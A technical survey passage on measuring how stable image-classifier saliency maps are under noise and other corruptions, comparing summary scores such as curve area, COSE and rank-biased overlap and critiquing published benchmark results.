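The ratio to a reference is the similarity that one method or network loses, divided by the similarity that a reference loses under the same noise.

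Researchers have published scores based on the area under a map-similarity curve, but for changes such as rotation and brightness rather than noise. Averaging over levels and dividing by a reference value are standard for classifier accuracy. These scores, like the initial slope and the tolerated noise level, use standard parts but have no single agreed definition for saliency maps of noisy inputs, so a paper should state exactly how it computes them.

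### Two curves with the same area

Suppose a sweep gives these similarities for two map methods:

| σ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve A | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Curve B | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

The maps behind curve A hardly change until σ = 0.2 and then lose most of their similarity. The maps behind curve B change a lot under the weakest noise but little after that. Both curves have a normalised area of 0.6625, but A is better on some of the other scores and B is better on others.

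| Summary score | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised area, σ = 0 to 0.4 | 0.6625 | 0.6625 | tie |
| Normalised area, σ = 0 to 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.76 | A |
| Mean over the four noisy levels | 0.55 | 0.60 | B |
| Similarity lost per unit of σ, first step | 0.5 | 3.0 | A |
| Tolerated noise level, threshold 0.8 | 0.21 | 0.07 | A |
| Tolerated noise level, threshold 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.40 | B |

B has the higher mean even though the areas are equal, because the mean gives full weight to σ = 0.4, where B's lead is largest. The curves cross at a similarity of about 0.60, so A scores higher with any threshold above that and B with any threshold below it. With a similarity threshold of 0.4, curve B stays above the threshold throughout the sweep, so the experimenter can only report that its tolerated noise level exceeds σ = 0.4.

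Which curve is better depends on how noisy the images are in practice. If 90% of a camera's images had noise of σ = 0.1 and the rest had σ = 0.4, the average similarity would be 0.87 for A and 0.68 for B. This weighted average estimates the similarity to expect from that camera, whereas the unweighted area under the curve treats every noise level up to $\sigma_{\max}$ as equally common.

The sweep's endpoint has a similar effect. Stopping at σ = 0.2 turns the tie into a clear win for A. One solution is to base the limit on the classifier's behaviour. Dombrowski and colleagues, for example, choose noise that doesn't significantly change the network's output. Such a limit is easier to justify than an arbitrary σ, but it differs between networks. A network whose output is more robust to noise gets a longer sweep, and the stronger noise may lower its maps' average similarity.

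The initial slope depends on the size of the first step. In a smooth network, the cosine similarity of gradient maps falls in proportion to σ² under weak noise. If similarity follows $1-5\sigma^2$, a first step of 0.1 gives a similarity of 0.95, a loss of 0.5 per unit of σ. A first step of 0.05 gives 0.9875, a loss of 0.25 per unit. The slope at σ = 0 is zero. In a ReLU network with evenly spread switching points, the initial slope approaches a negative value, not zero, as the step shrinks.

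### Dividing by a reference

Hendrycks and Dietterich use a reference to combine accuracy results across 15 types of image corruption. For network $f$ and corruption $c$, they add up the error rates $E$ at five severity levels and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older convolutional network:

$$\text{CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. Without dividing by AlexNet's error, a corruption that hides the object, such as fog, would count for more than a mild one, such as a change in brightness. Hendrycks and Dietterich say that any other baseline would do in place of AlexNet.

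They also define a relative version, which subtracts each network's error on clean images before dividing:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}^f-E_{\text{clean}}^f\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}-E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\big)}$$

Corruption error and relative error can rank networks differently. Suppose corruption raises the reference's average error from 40% to 80%, one network's from 35% to 45% and another's from 15% to 40%. The second network has the lower corruption error, 0.50 against 0.56, but the higher relative error, 0.63 against 0.25. Similarly, in the benchmark, the mCE fell from 100% for AlexNet to 76.7% for ResNet-50, but robustness itself appeared to decline from AlexNet to ResNet when measured by the relative scores.

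For map similarity, the loss $1-D(\sigma)$ can replace the error rate. A method without randomness has zero loss at σ = 0, so its relative and non-relative scores are the same. LIME and SmoothGrad involve randomness, so they already have some loss at σ = 0, which only the relative score removes.

The order of summing and dividing matters too. Over the four noisy levels, curve A loses 1.80 in total and curve B loses 1.60, so A's loss is 1.13 times B's. Dividing at each level and then averaging the ratios makes A's loss 1.01 times B's, but B's loss 2.42 times A's, so each curve appears worse when the other is the reference. Summing first, as Hendrycks and Dietterich do across severity levels, avoids this contradiction.

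Ratios of similarities are even less reliable than ratios of losses, because the similarity in the denominator can be close to zero. *SAM* (2020) reports that, under added noise, gradient maps from robust classifiers had an average Spearman correlation about 36 times that of ordinary classifiers. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the ordinary classifiers' average must have been below 0.03. If it had been 0.01 lower, the ratio would have risen by more than half, even though the maps would have barely changed. Reporting the two correlations would be more informative than reporting their ratio.

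### Published scores based on area

Tětková and Hansen (2023), in *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods*, compute a normalised area under a map-similarity curve. They alter ImageNet photographs by changing the brightness, hue or saturation, or by rotating, scaling or shifting the image, in equal steps. At each step they record the correlation between the new map and the original, after applying the same rotation or shift to the original map where necessary. They also record the probability that the network gives to the target class. They then divide one area by the other:

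$$S=\frac{\text{area under the map-correlation curve}}{\text{area under the class-probability curve}}$$

A value below 1 means the maps are less stable than the predictions. Each range is wide enough that the target-class probability falls by at least 10% on average at one end.

On a ResNet-50, the input gradient scored 0.47 for brightness and 0.13 for rotation. Guided backpropagation scored 1.01 and 0.82. One variant of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network layer by layer, scored 0.92 and 0.80. Guided backpropagation was among the most stable methods but did poorly on a faithfulness test that blacks out the most salient pixels first, while the LRP variants did well on both stability and faithfulness.

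Dividing by the probability area changes little in comparisons between methods on one network, because all the methods share the same probabilities. In comparisons between networks, it can give a better score to the less stable classifier, even when its maps are no more stable. For example, if two networks both have a map area of 0.60 but probability areas of 0.95 and 0.75, their scores are 0.63 and 0.80.

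Tětková and Hansen shift each curve upwards so that it starts at 1, which adds another distortion. A fall in probability from 0.6 to 0.3 becomes a fall from 1 to 0.7, although the probability has halved. Dividing each curve by its starting value would give a fall from 1 to 0.5.

*Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) uses the same kind of area ratio, again for six common image changes rather than noise. The calculation would work unchanged in a noise sweep, with σ on the horizontal axis.

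The area under the degradation curve is uninformative if the noise never changes the map. *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio* (2026) tested its own method for ranking image patches on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95% accuracy. As σ rose from 0 to 0.10, accuracy fell, but the Spearman correlation and the Jaccard index for the top eight patches both stayed at 1.00. The area would therefore be 1, the slope 0 and the tolerated noise level unknown, as for a method that always returns the same map. The paper added the noise after normalisation, so with the usual scaling for CIFAR-10, σ = 0.10 corresponds to about 0.02 or 0.025 on the 0–1 pixel scale. Stronger noise might have distinguished this method from one that always returns the same map.

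### Correcting for chance similarity

A summary score inherits the chance level of its similarity measure. If unrelated maps have similarity $D_0(\sigma)$, the experimenter can rescale the curve at each noise level so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1:

$$D^*(\sigma)=\frac{D(\sigma)-D_0(\sigma)}{1-D_0(\sigma)}$$

When both methods have the same constant chance level, the correction can't change which has the larger area. But chance levels often differ between methods, especially for SSIM. Suppose method A makes grainy maps with a chance level of 0.05, and method B makes smooth ones with a chance level of 0.45. The correction gives A an area of 0.64 and B an area of 0.39, which breaks the tie. At σ = 0.4, it reduces B's similarity from 0.50 to 0.09, because almost all the similarity in B's apparently steady tail is due to chance.

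Differences of this size are realistic. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) compared maps from trained networks with maps from the same networks after full weight randomisation. On chest X-rays with pneumonia, the average SSIM was 0.17 for the input gradient, 0.37 for Grad-CAM and 0.72 for XRAI, which scores whole regions of the image. XRAI averaged 0.81 on a second X-ray dataset. These figures aren't exactly the chance level for a noise sweep, since both maps came from the same image and could share its outlines. But they show that a raw SSIM of 0.7 can indicate substantial agreement for one method and no meaningful agreement for another.

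### A threshold in use

*CAMEO* (Attia and Mukherjee, 2026) uses a stability threshold to decide how to train a skin-cancer classifier. Such classifiers can learn to rely on the surrounding skin instead of the lesion, so CAMEO uses saliency maps to locate the lesion and then repaints the rest of the image in other skin tones. Before repainting, it checks whether the map is stable by adding Gaussian noise too weak to see (σ = 0.01) to the image three times. It flags the image as unstable if the average SSIM between the clean Grad-CAM map and the noisy ones is below 0.7.

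Of 3,000 training images, 744 (24.8%) fell below the threshold. SSIM ranged from 0.451 to 0.967, with a mean of 0.758 and a median of 0.766. Attia and Mukherjee keep the flagged images because medical data is scarce. They train on each flagged image with two repainted copies instead of one, using tones from all six Fitzpatrick skin types rather than only the three nearest the original.

The proportion of unstable images depends heavily on the threshold. Half the images would be unstable at a threshold of 0.766. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023), which deals with weight randomisation, counts two maps as similar only if their SSIM is at least 0.99, a threshold based on an earlier study of how people judge image quality. All 3,000 images would be unstable by that standard. But the average XRAI map from a fully randomised network in the X-ray study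 would pass CAMEO's threshold of 0.7.

Three noise samples are also few for deciding whether to flag an individual image. If SSIM varies between samples with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of three has a standard error of 0.058. The average for an image with a true mean of 0.75 would then fall below 0.7 about one time in five. The count of 744 would be roughly reproducible, but the list of flagged images would change from run to run.

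Attia and Mukherjee interpret a low score as a sign that the map follows something other than the lesion, but a map may also change because the network's function is strongly curved near that image. A high score doesn't show that the map is on the lesion. They found that Grad-CAM++ consistently highlighted a ruler in the corner of many photographs, which they remove in a separate step. In 1,559 images, more than 40% of the saliency lay near the image border. Even if all 744 unstable images were among these, at least 815 images passed the stability check with much of their saliency in the wrong place. The check also tests Grad-CAM maps, while the lesion outline comes from Grad-CAM++ and Integrated Gradients, which may respond to noise differently.

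### Averaging over images and estimating uncertainty

An experimenter can average the curves of all images and then compute one score, or compute a score for each image and average the scores. Both orders give the same area, provided every image has a value at every noise level, but they usually give different tolerated noise levels. Suppose curves A and B belong to two images instead of two methods. With a threshold of 0.5, their tolerated levels are 0.26 and 0.40, which average 0.33, but the average of the two curves crosses 0.5 at σ = 0.28.

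Scoring each image first is better for the tolerated noise level, because it shows how many images have fragile maps. Some curves may never reach the threshold, so the median is a safer summary than the mean. If the analysis drops noisy copies with a changed prediction, even the area depends on whether averaging or scoring comes first, because averaging the curves first gives an image less weight at noise levels where more of its copies were dropped, while scoring first weights all images equally.

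A confidence interval should reflect the number of images, not the number of noisy copies. For example, if the area under the curve has a standard deviation of 0.2 between images, 100 images give a 95% interval of about ±0.04. With 25 noisy copies of each image, treating all 2,500 curves as independent would give ±0.008, which is far too narrow. A bootstrap avoids this error by drawing images at random with replacement, keeping each image's curves together, and recomputing the score. After several thousand repeats, the middle 95% of the scores forms the interval.

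Two methods should be compared on the same images and noise samples, by bootstrapping the difference between their scores on each image. Images that are difficult for one method are often difficult for the other, so the difference varies less than either score. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.05 across images, the confidence interval for its mean over 100 images is ±0.01. That is narrow enough to detect a difference that could be missed by comparing separate intervals of ±0.04 for each method.

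These intervals only cover the choice of images. For CAMEO's 24.8%, sampling error is about ±1.5 percentage points, which is tiny compared with the effect of moving the threshold. Results can also vary when the network is retrained. *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio* reports clean accuracy over three training runs but tests noise on only one of those networks, so resampling images can't show whether the other two behave the same way.

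### COSE

A saliency map that never changes would get the best possible result on every score described so far. Some published scores try to prevent this by also requiring the map to change when the prediction does.

Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023), in *COSE*, define consistency as the average SSIM between maps when the prediction stays the same. Sensitivity is the average of 1 − SSIM when the prediction changes. COSE is the harmonic mean of the two:

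$$\text{COSE}=\frac{2\times\text{consistency}\times\text{sensitivity}}{\text{consistency}+\text{sensitivity}}\times100\%$$

COSE is the harmonic mean of consistency and sensitivity, so it is low if either is low. A constant map has a consistency of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, so its COSE is 0.

They test changes that the networks were trained on, such as flips, rotation, blur and contrast, rather than random noise. They argue that for images unlike the training data, it is hard to justify any expectation about how the map should behave. Sensitivity also includes comparisons between the finished network and versions saved earlier in its training, whenever the two predictions differ.

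The evaluation covered seven map methods, eight models and five datasets. Grad-CAM had the highest average COSE, 64.7%, and came first in 65% of the settings. The others were a blur-based variant of Integrated Gradients (63.2%), standard Integrated Gradients (61.3%), LIME (60.1%), SmoothGrad (57.9%), Guided IG, another variant of Integrated Gradients (54.7%), and Grad-CAM++ (54.6%). Every method scored higher on average for transformers than for convolutional networks.

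A method can get a COSE of up to 50% even if its maps don't respond to changes in the prediction. If the maps have an average SSIM of $s$ whether or not the prediction changes, consistency is $s$ and sensitivity is $1-s$, so COSE is $2s(1-s)$, which peaks at 50% when $s=0.5$. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM++ scored between 40% and 45% on all five datasets, below that peak. Scores above 50% require the maps to differ more when the prediction changes than when it stays the same. Grad-CAM's 64.7% implies that average SSIM is at least 0.29 lower when the prediction changes, though some of that gap could come from the partly trained networks rather than from changes to the image.

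The constants in the SSIM formula may also affect the scores. Daroya and colleagues print them as 0.01 and 0.03, but the usual values for maps scaled from 0 to 1 are the squares of those numbers. With the printed constants, two unrelated windows, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, could have an SSIM of up to 0.60, compared with 0.04 with the usual constants. If Daroya and colleagues used the printed values, they would raise consistency and lower sensitivity for maps with little contrast.

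COSE could also stay flat as noise increases, even if the maps change substantially. As the changes to the image grew stronger, average consistency fell and sensitivity rose, so COSE stayed about the same. (The figure's caption describes the opposite directions for changes in colour and brightness.) Consistency and sensitivity therefore need separate curves.

### Consistency times responsiveness

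Sarkar and colleagues designed a similar score for noise and other image degradations. It builds on their use of rank-biased overlap (RBO) to compare patch rankings:

$$\text{RM}=\operatorname{median}\big(\text{RBO}\mid\hat y\text{ unchanged}\big)\times\text{AUC}$$

The first factor is consistency, and the second is responsiveness, which measures how well RBO separates noisy images whose predicted class changed from those whose predicted class did not. Sarkar and colleagues train a linear classifier to predict from RBO whether the class changed, and compute the area under its ROC curve (AUC). If RBO tends to be lower when the class changes, this AUC is the probability that a random image with a changed class has a lower RBO than a random image with an unchanged class, counting ties as half. The AUC is 1 for complete separation and 0.5 for none.

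The main results cover six methods from the Grad-CAM family, four networks, five datasets and eight kinds of degradation. Grad-CAM++ has the highest score in all 160 combinations of network, dataset and degradation. On ImageNet with ResNet-50 and Gaussian noise, for example, it scores 0.419, followed by Grad-CAM at 0.374, HiResCAM at 0.344, XGradCAM at 0.236, Eigen-CAM at 0.215 and Ablation-CAM at 0.210.

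A map that never changes, such as a bright disc in the middle of every image, would outscore all six methods, although responsiveness was supposed to penalise such maps. Its RBO is always 1, so its consistency is 1. Every comparison is a tie, so its AUC is 0.5 and the product is 0.5. The highest score in the main results is 0.481, for Grad-CAM++ on a vision transformer.

Replacing AUC with $2\,\text{AUC}-1$ would fix this, because the constant map would then score 0. Pooling several noise levels can still inflate the score. Suppose a method's maps don't depend on the prediction, and its RBO is 0.8 under weak noise and 0.5 under strong noise. If the class changes in 5% of weakly noisy images and 60% of strongly noisy ones, the pooled AUC is 0.81. The method appears responsive only because strong noise changes both the maps and the predictions more than weak noise does. Computing the AUC separately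 at each noise level would give the correct result, 0.5.

The ranking also conflicts with COSE. On Caltech 101 with ResNet-50, Daroya and colleagues report COSE scores of 61.9% for Grad-CAM and 45.4% for Grad-CAM++, while Sarkar and colleagues report 0.379 for Grad-CAM and 0.425 for Grad-CAM++ under Gaussian noise. The experiments use different image changes and similarity measures, and only COSE includes partly trained networks, so each ranking could be correct for its own conditions. But the two scores have nearly the same purpose, and a user choosing between these methods would pick a different one depending on which score they used.

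### Problems in the reported values

The scores in Sarkar and colleagues' tables differ between methods but vary surprisingly little with the kind of degradation. For Grad-CAM++ on ImageNet with ResNet-50, the eight kinds of degradation give scores from 0.411 to 0.421, with a reported spread of 0.03 to 0.06 around each. Those eight include both salt-and-pepper noise, which alters at most 1% of the pixels, and adversarial attacks, which often change the prediction.

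Eigen-CAM's results are hard to reconcile with the formula. Its maps barely change, so it should score close to the constant map's 0.5, but its scores in the main results are between 0.21 and 0.25. If the AUC is at least 0.5, as it should be for a classifier fitted to the same data, a score of 0.215 means a median RBO of at most 0.43, which is too low for maps that barely change.

In an ImageNet ablation with low, medium and high degradation, Eigen-CAM's score at the low level jumps to between 0.640 and 0.755 for everything except adversarial attacks, while the other five methods gain only 0.012 to 0.024. Sarkar and colleagues explain that weak noise rarely changes the prediction, so consistency dominates the score. But the formula also multiplies by AUC, and since RBO can't exceed 1, a score of 0.755 requires an AUC of at least 0.755. That would make Eigen-CAM quite responsive, contrary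 to their explanation.

The low setting for motion blur is a kernel one pixel wide, which leaves the image unchanged. Every method should therefore have an RBO of exactly 1, and the AUC would be undefined because no predictions change. But the table lists 0.384 for Grad-CAM, 0.640 for Eigen-CAM and 0.228 for Ablation-CAM. Poisson noise has no adjustable strength, but Eigen-CAM scores 0.755 in its low row and 0.220 in the other two.

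The medium and high rows are identical for every method and degradation, including the reported spread. For JPEG compression, these rows represent quality settings of 50 and 10, which produce visibly different images. The ablation therefore contains no usable information about what happens as noise increases from medium to high, and it can't support the claim that Grad-CAM++ and HiResCAM hold up well over that range.

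Other tables also repeat values. The average scores for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 match those for the ordinary ResNet-50 to three decimal places in all 48 entries. In a comparison with SmoothGrad, the SmoothGrad scores match those of Grad-CAM in the main results, and the scores labelled Eigen-CAM match those of XGradCAM. Copying or labelling errors could explain much of this, but the tables are weak evidence about adversarial training or SmoothGrad until someone corrects them. Sarkar and colleagues say their code is public, so another group could rerun each noise level separately and report consistency and responsiveness as two curves.

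## How map methods and noise types compare in benchmarks

Random noise changes saliency maps much less than a deliberate attack does. Ghorbani and colleagues compared the two in 2017, using the input gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on SqueezeNet, a small ImageNet classifier. Random changes of ±8 per pixel were enough to push most of the 1,000 most salient pixels out of the top 1,000. The attacks stayed within the same limit per pixel, but used 300 optimisation steps either to lower the saliency of the top pixels or to move the map's centre of mass. Both attacks reduced the top-pixel overlap and the rank correlation with the original map far more than random changes did, without changing the predicted class. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

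The random changes disturbed small areas of the maps but mostly preserved their overall shape. A coarse map such as Grad-CAM's should therefore do well in a noise test, and it usually does in later benchmarks, though not by every similarity measure.

### The Feature Attribution Stability Suite

The Feature Attribution Stability Suite (FASS), which Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar released in April 2026, covers Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, LIME and GradientSHAP. GradientSHAP is a relative of Integrated Gradients that estimates its average from random samples. The suite tests these methods on three convolutional networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and ConvNeXt-Tiny) and on the vision transformer ViT-B/16, which cuts the image into patches and passes information between all of them.

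The images are 40,000 from ImageNet, 10,000 from CIFAR-10 and up to 30,000 from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with several objects. FASS changes each image in five ways:

- Gaussian noise at σ = 0.15, clipped to the 0–1 range
- a rotation of 15 degrees
- a sideways shift of 20 pixels
- a 1.5-fold increase in brightness
- JPEG compression at quality 40

The benchmark compares the maps only if the top class stays the same. The table gives scores averaged over all networks and the five changes, so no score measures the effect of noise alone. The overall score is the mean of SSIM, the rescaled Spearman correlation and the Jaccard index for the top 100 values. The column of actual Spearman correlations gives the values with the rescaling reversed.

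| Images | Map method | SSIM | Spearman, rescaled | Spearman, actual | Top-100 Jaccard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Grad-CAM | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| ImageNet | Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| ImageNet | GradientSHAP | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| ImageNet | LIME | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | Grad-CAM | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
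| CIFAR-10 | Integrated Gradients | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | GradientSHAP | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | LIME | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| COCO | Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| COCO | Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| COCO | GradientSHAP | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.43 |
| COCO | LIME | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.32 |

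Grad-CAM scores highest on every component and every dataset. The order of the other methods is less certain. LIME ranks last overall, but it scores higher than Integrated Gradients on the Jaccard index for all three datasets. On ImageNet, nearly all of Integrated Gradients' overall lead over LIME comes from SSIM, which can be high even for unrelated maps if they are mostly low-contrast.

LIME's Jaccard index is hard to interpret too. Its patches cover about 500 pixels each, and every pixel in a patch has the same value. With three colour channels, about 1,500 values tie for the highest, so which 100 count as the top depends on how the software orders ties.

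Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar conclude that the choice of map method matters more than the network. They report an average gap of 0.21 between Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, while the largest difference between networks for one method is 0.09. But Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP differ by less than 0.05 on every dataset, so changing the network can matter more than switching between two pixel-level methods.

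Two other statements conflict with the table. The first is that Grad-CAM's ImageNet scores range from 0.790 on ResNet-50 to 0.829 on ConvNeXt-Tiny. Their average in the table is 0.722, and an average can't be lower than the lowest score. The second is that every method is most stable on ImageNet, then CIFAR-10, then COCO, but in the table the three methods other than Grad-CAM all score highest on CIFAR-10.

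Maps get lower FASS stability scores under rotation and shifts (0.50) than under noise and brightness changes (0.56), and Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar infer that tests with noise alone overestimate stability. However, unlike Tětková and Hansen's method, FASS doesn't rotate or shift the original map to match the altered image, so a map that followed the object perfectly would still lose points. The lack of alignment also favours Grad-CAM, because a shift of 20 pixels is smaller than one 32-pixel cell of its usual grid.

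The networks had no extra training on CIFAR-10 or COCO. For CIFAR-10, they kept their 1,000 ImageNet classes and classified enlarged 32 by 32 images. For COCO, each network received a new final layer with 80 outputs, whose class scores would be arbitrary mixtures of features without training. Grad-CAM still scores 0.67 on COCO, close to its 0.72 on ImageNet. If the final layer was untrained, most of Grad-CAM's stability doesn't depend on the network having learned the classes its maps are supposed to explain.

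FASS tests each change at only one strength, so it can't show how strong a change must be before a map starts to fail. Its noise level, σ = 0.15, is above the highest setting that Sarkar and colleagues used.

### Contradictions in the retention rates

FASS also reports how many images kept their predicted class, but its two retention tables can't both be right.

| Change to the image | Average retention | Highest retention in any condition |
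|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 34.5% | 94.4% |
| Rotation | 30.9% | 88.1% |
| JPEG compression | 1.0% | 11.7% |
| Brightness | 0.8% | 9.0% |
| Shift | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The second table gives average retention by dataset: 63.3% for ImageNet, 28.9% for COCO and 11.5% for CIFAR-10. The ImageNet average is impossible, because even a dataset with the highest retention for every change would average only 40.8%.

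The two tables' overall averages also disagree, at 13.5% and 34.6%. They should match, because every dataset goes through the same five changes on the same four networks. If the first table left out ImageNet, that could explain the impossible maximum, but the averages would still differ, at 13.5% and 20.2%.

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar also state that every condition retained at least 553 pairs, but a retention of at most 0.6% for shifts would leave no more than 240 pairs from 40,000 images. The number of images behind the scores for shifts, brightness and compression is therefore unknown and could be very small. The results for noise and rotation are more credible where retention was high, but average retention under noise was only 34.5%, so noise changed the predicted class in about two thirds of cases.

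### Medical images under noise, compression and attack

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues at the University of Genoa and Ca' Foscari University of Venice tested eight map methods on four convolutional networks and two methods on four transformers. They trained the networks on photographs of skin lesions, retinal scans and chest X-rays, all at 224 by 224 pixels. The natural corruptions were speckle noise, JPEG compression and reduced contrast, each at one default setting.

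They kept only the positive values of each map and compared maps by SSIM, Euclidean distance and a new agreement score. The agreement score averages each map over 3 by 3 windows, scales it to sum to 1, and subtracts the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, from 1:

$$\rho = 1-\text{JSD}(D_a\,\|\,D_b)$$

These results are for ResNet-50 on the skin images with speckle noise. FinerCAM is a Grad-CAM variant that contrasts the target class with similar classes. A lower distance means a more stable map.

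| Map method | Agreement | SSIM | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.83 | 0.78 | 25.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.75 | 0.61 | 9.6 |
| Input gradient | 0.74 | 0.27 | 18.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.71 | 0.68 | 34.7 |
| FinerCAM | 0.70 | 0.67 | 35.5 |
| Gradient × image | 0.63 | 0.19 | 18.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.61 | 0.23 | 17.7 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.58 | 0.33 | 13.9 |

The three methods of the Grad-CAM family rank best by SSIM and worst by Euclidean distance. The same reversal occurs throughout the speckle results. Grad-CAM beats Integrated Gradients by SSIM in all 12 combinations of convolutional network and dataset, by agreement in 10 and by Euclidean distance in none.

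The size of the map values probably explains the distances. A Grad-CAM map is bright over a large area, so a moderate change affects thousands of pixels. A pixel-level map scaled by its maximum usually has a few bright pixels and many near zero, so even two unrelated maps can have a small distance between them. Scaling every map to length one would remove this effect.

The agreement score has the opposite weakness. It is about 0.9 for two unrelated maps of independent Gaussian values with negatives removed, because averaging over windows makes both maps nearly uniform. Real maps score lower because their values are more concentrated, but evenly spread grain still raises the score. This could explain why the input gradient has an agreement of 0.74 but an SSIM of only 0.27. Repetto and colleagues instead take such results as a sign that the gradient map keeps its overall structure.

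The type of corruption also affects the ranking. The next table gives the SSIM for the same network and images. The attack changes each pixel by at most 2/255, about 0.008, and must not change the prediction.

| Map method | Reduced contrast | JPEG | Speckle | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
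| SmoothGrad | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Input gradient | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Classifier accuracy | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.73 | prediction kept |

An attack too weak to see changes Grad-CAM maps more than speckle noise that lowers accuracy from 0.91 to 0.73. The speckle changes Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT maps slightly more than the attack does. An attacker can coordinate changes to the input so that they don't cancel out over Grad-CAM's coarse grid, so good results under random noise are weak evidence of resistance to attack.

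SmoothGrad scores almost the same in every column, probably because its random sampling limits the SSIM to about 0.62 even between two runs on the same clean image. Repeating SmoothGrad on the clean images would show whether this is the cause.

The best method by SSIM also depends on the network. With speckle noise on the skin images, Grad-CAM++ scores higher than SmoothGrad on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, but SmoothGrad scores higher on VGG16 (0.80 to 0.66) and ConvNeXt (0.81 to 0.45). Under speckle, ConvNeXt has the least stable Grad-CAM maps of the four networks by SSIM on all three datasets. In FASS, however, the smaller ConvNeXt-Tiny has the most stable Grad-CAM maps on ImageNet. Differences in training, images or network size could explain this, but the result for one version of an architecture clearly doesn't carry over to every other version.

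Repetto and colleagues say that maps change even when predictions don't. The attack results support this because the attack had to preserve the predicted class. The speckle results are weaker evidence because they include every test image, even those whose predicted class changed. Speckle lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on the skin images by 18 percentage points, so the predicted class changed for at least 18% of them. Among the natural corruptions, reduced contrast is the better example because it hardly affected accuracy but left Integrated Gradients with an SSIM of 0.52.

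### Tests at several noise levels

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kanamugire and Djoumessi (2026) added increasing amounts of noise to images of blood cells, which their networks classified as healthy or infected with malaria. They used Gaussian noise at σ = 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.35 and 0.5, salt-and-pepper noise on 1% to 30% of the pixels, and blur. The maps came from ResNet-18, MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet-B0.

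The Spearman correlation between clean and noisy Grad-CAM maps stayed above 0.9 under mild corruption and fell as the corruption increased. At σ = 0.05, the maps highlighted the same region more faintly and over a wider area, but at σ = 0.5 the highlighted region had moved. EfficientNet-B0 had the lowest correlations overall, and only ResNet-18's maps stayed stable under moderate Gaussian noise.

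These correlations need to be compared with a chance level. The parasite is often near the middle of the image, and the Grad-CAM maps highlight the middle too, so even maps of two different cells could have a correlation well above zero. That would make a noisy map look more stable than it is.

Kanamugire and Djoumessi warn that a doctor could receive a confident, correct prediction with a corrupted map and have no sign that anything was wrong. Their own results partly contradict this, because confidence fell before accuracy did and map stability closely followed confidence. Low confidence would therefore often be a sign that the map was unreliable too.

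Each network had classified all 100 of its test images correctly before noise was added, so accuracy here equals the retention rate. Gaussian noise changed more predictions than salt-and-pepper noise. MobileNetV3, the network most robust to Gaussian noise, still fell to 96% at σ = 0.02, while ResNet-18 stayed at 100% with salt-and-pepper noise on 5% of the pixels. This is surprising because, on a mid-grey image, the salt-and-pepper noise has a root-mean-square size of 0.11, more than five times that of the Gaussian noise. Both kinds of noise also changed the maps greatly at the highest settings, but blur, which keeps the coarse shapes in the image, changed them much less.

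A sweep can also track the map's position instead of its similarity to the clean map. *Image-Domain Poisson-Perturbation Robustness of Ischemic Core/Penumbra—Bearing NCCT Slice Classification* (Ghosal, Ghosal and Lou, 2026) compared Grad-CAM maps with outlines of stroke damage on 242 brain CT slices from ten patients. The study added Poisson noise at five settings of λ, where a smaller λ means more noise.

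The noise was strong even at the mildest setting, λ = 40, where a pixel of brightness 0.5 has a standard deviation of 0.11. At λ = 1, every pixel is either fully black or fully white after clipping. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 that received the noisy slices directly, and for the same network when it received slices denoised by a second network. Average precision measures how well the classifier ranks slices with damage above those without. Overlap is the intersection of the damaged area and the top 10% of the map, divided by their union.

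| λ | Average precision, noisy | Map peak inside damage, noisy | Overlap, noisy | Map peak inside damage, denoised | Overlap, denoised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 3.7% | 0.085 | 13.6% | 0.043 |
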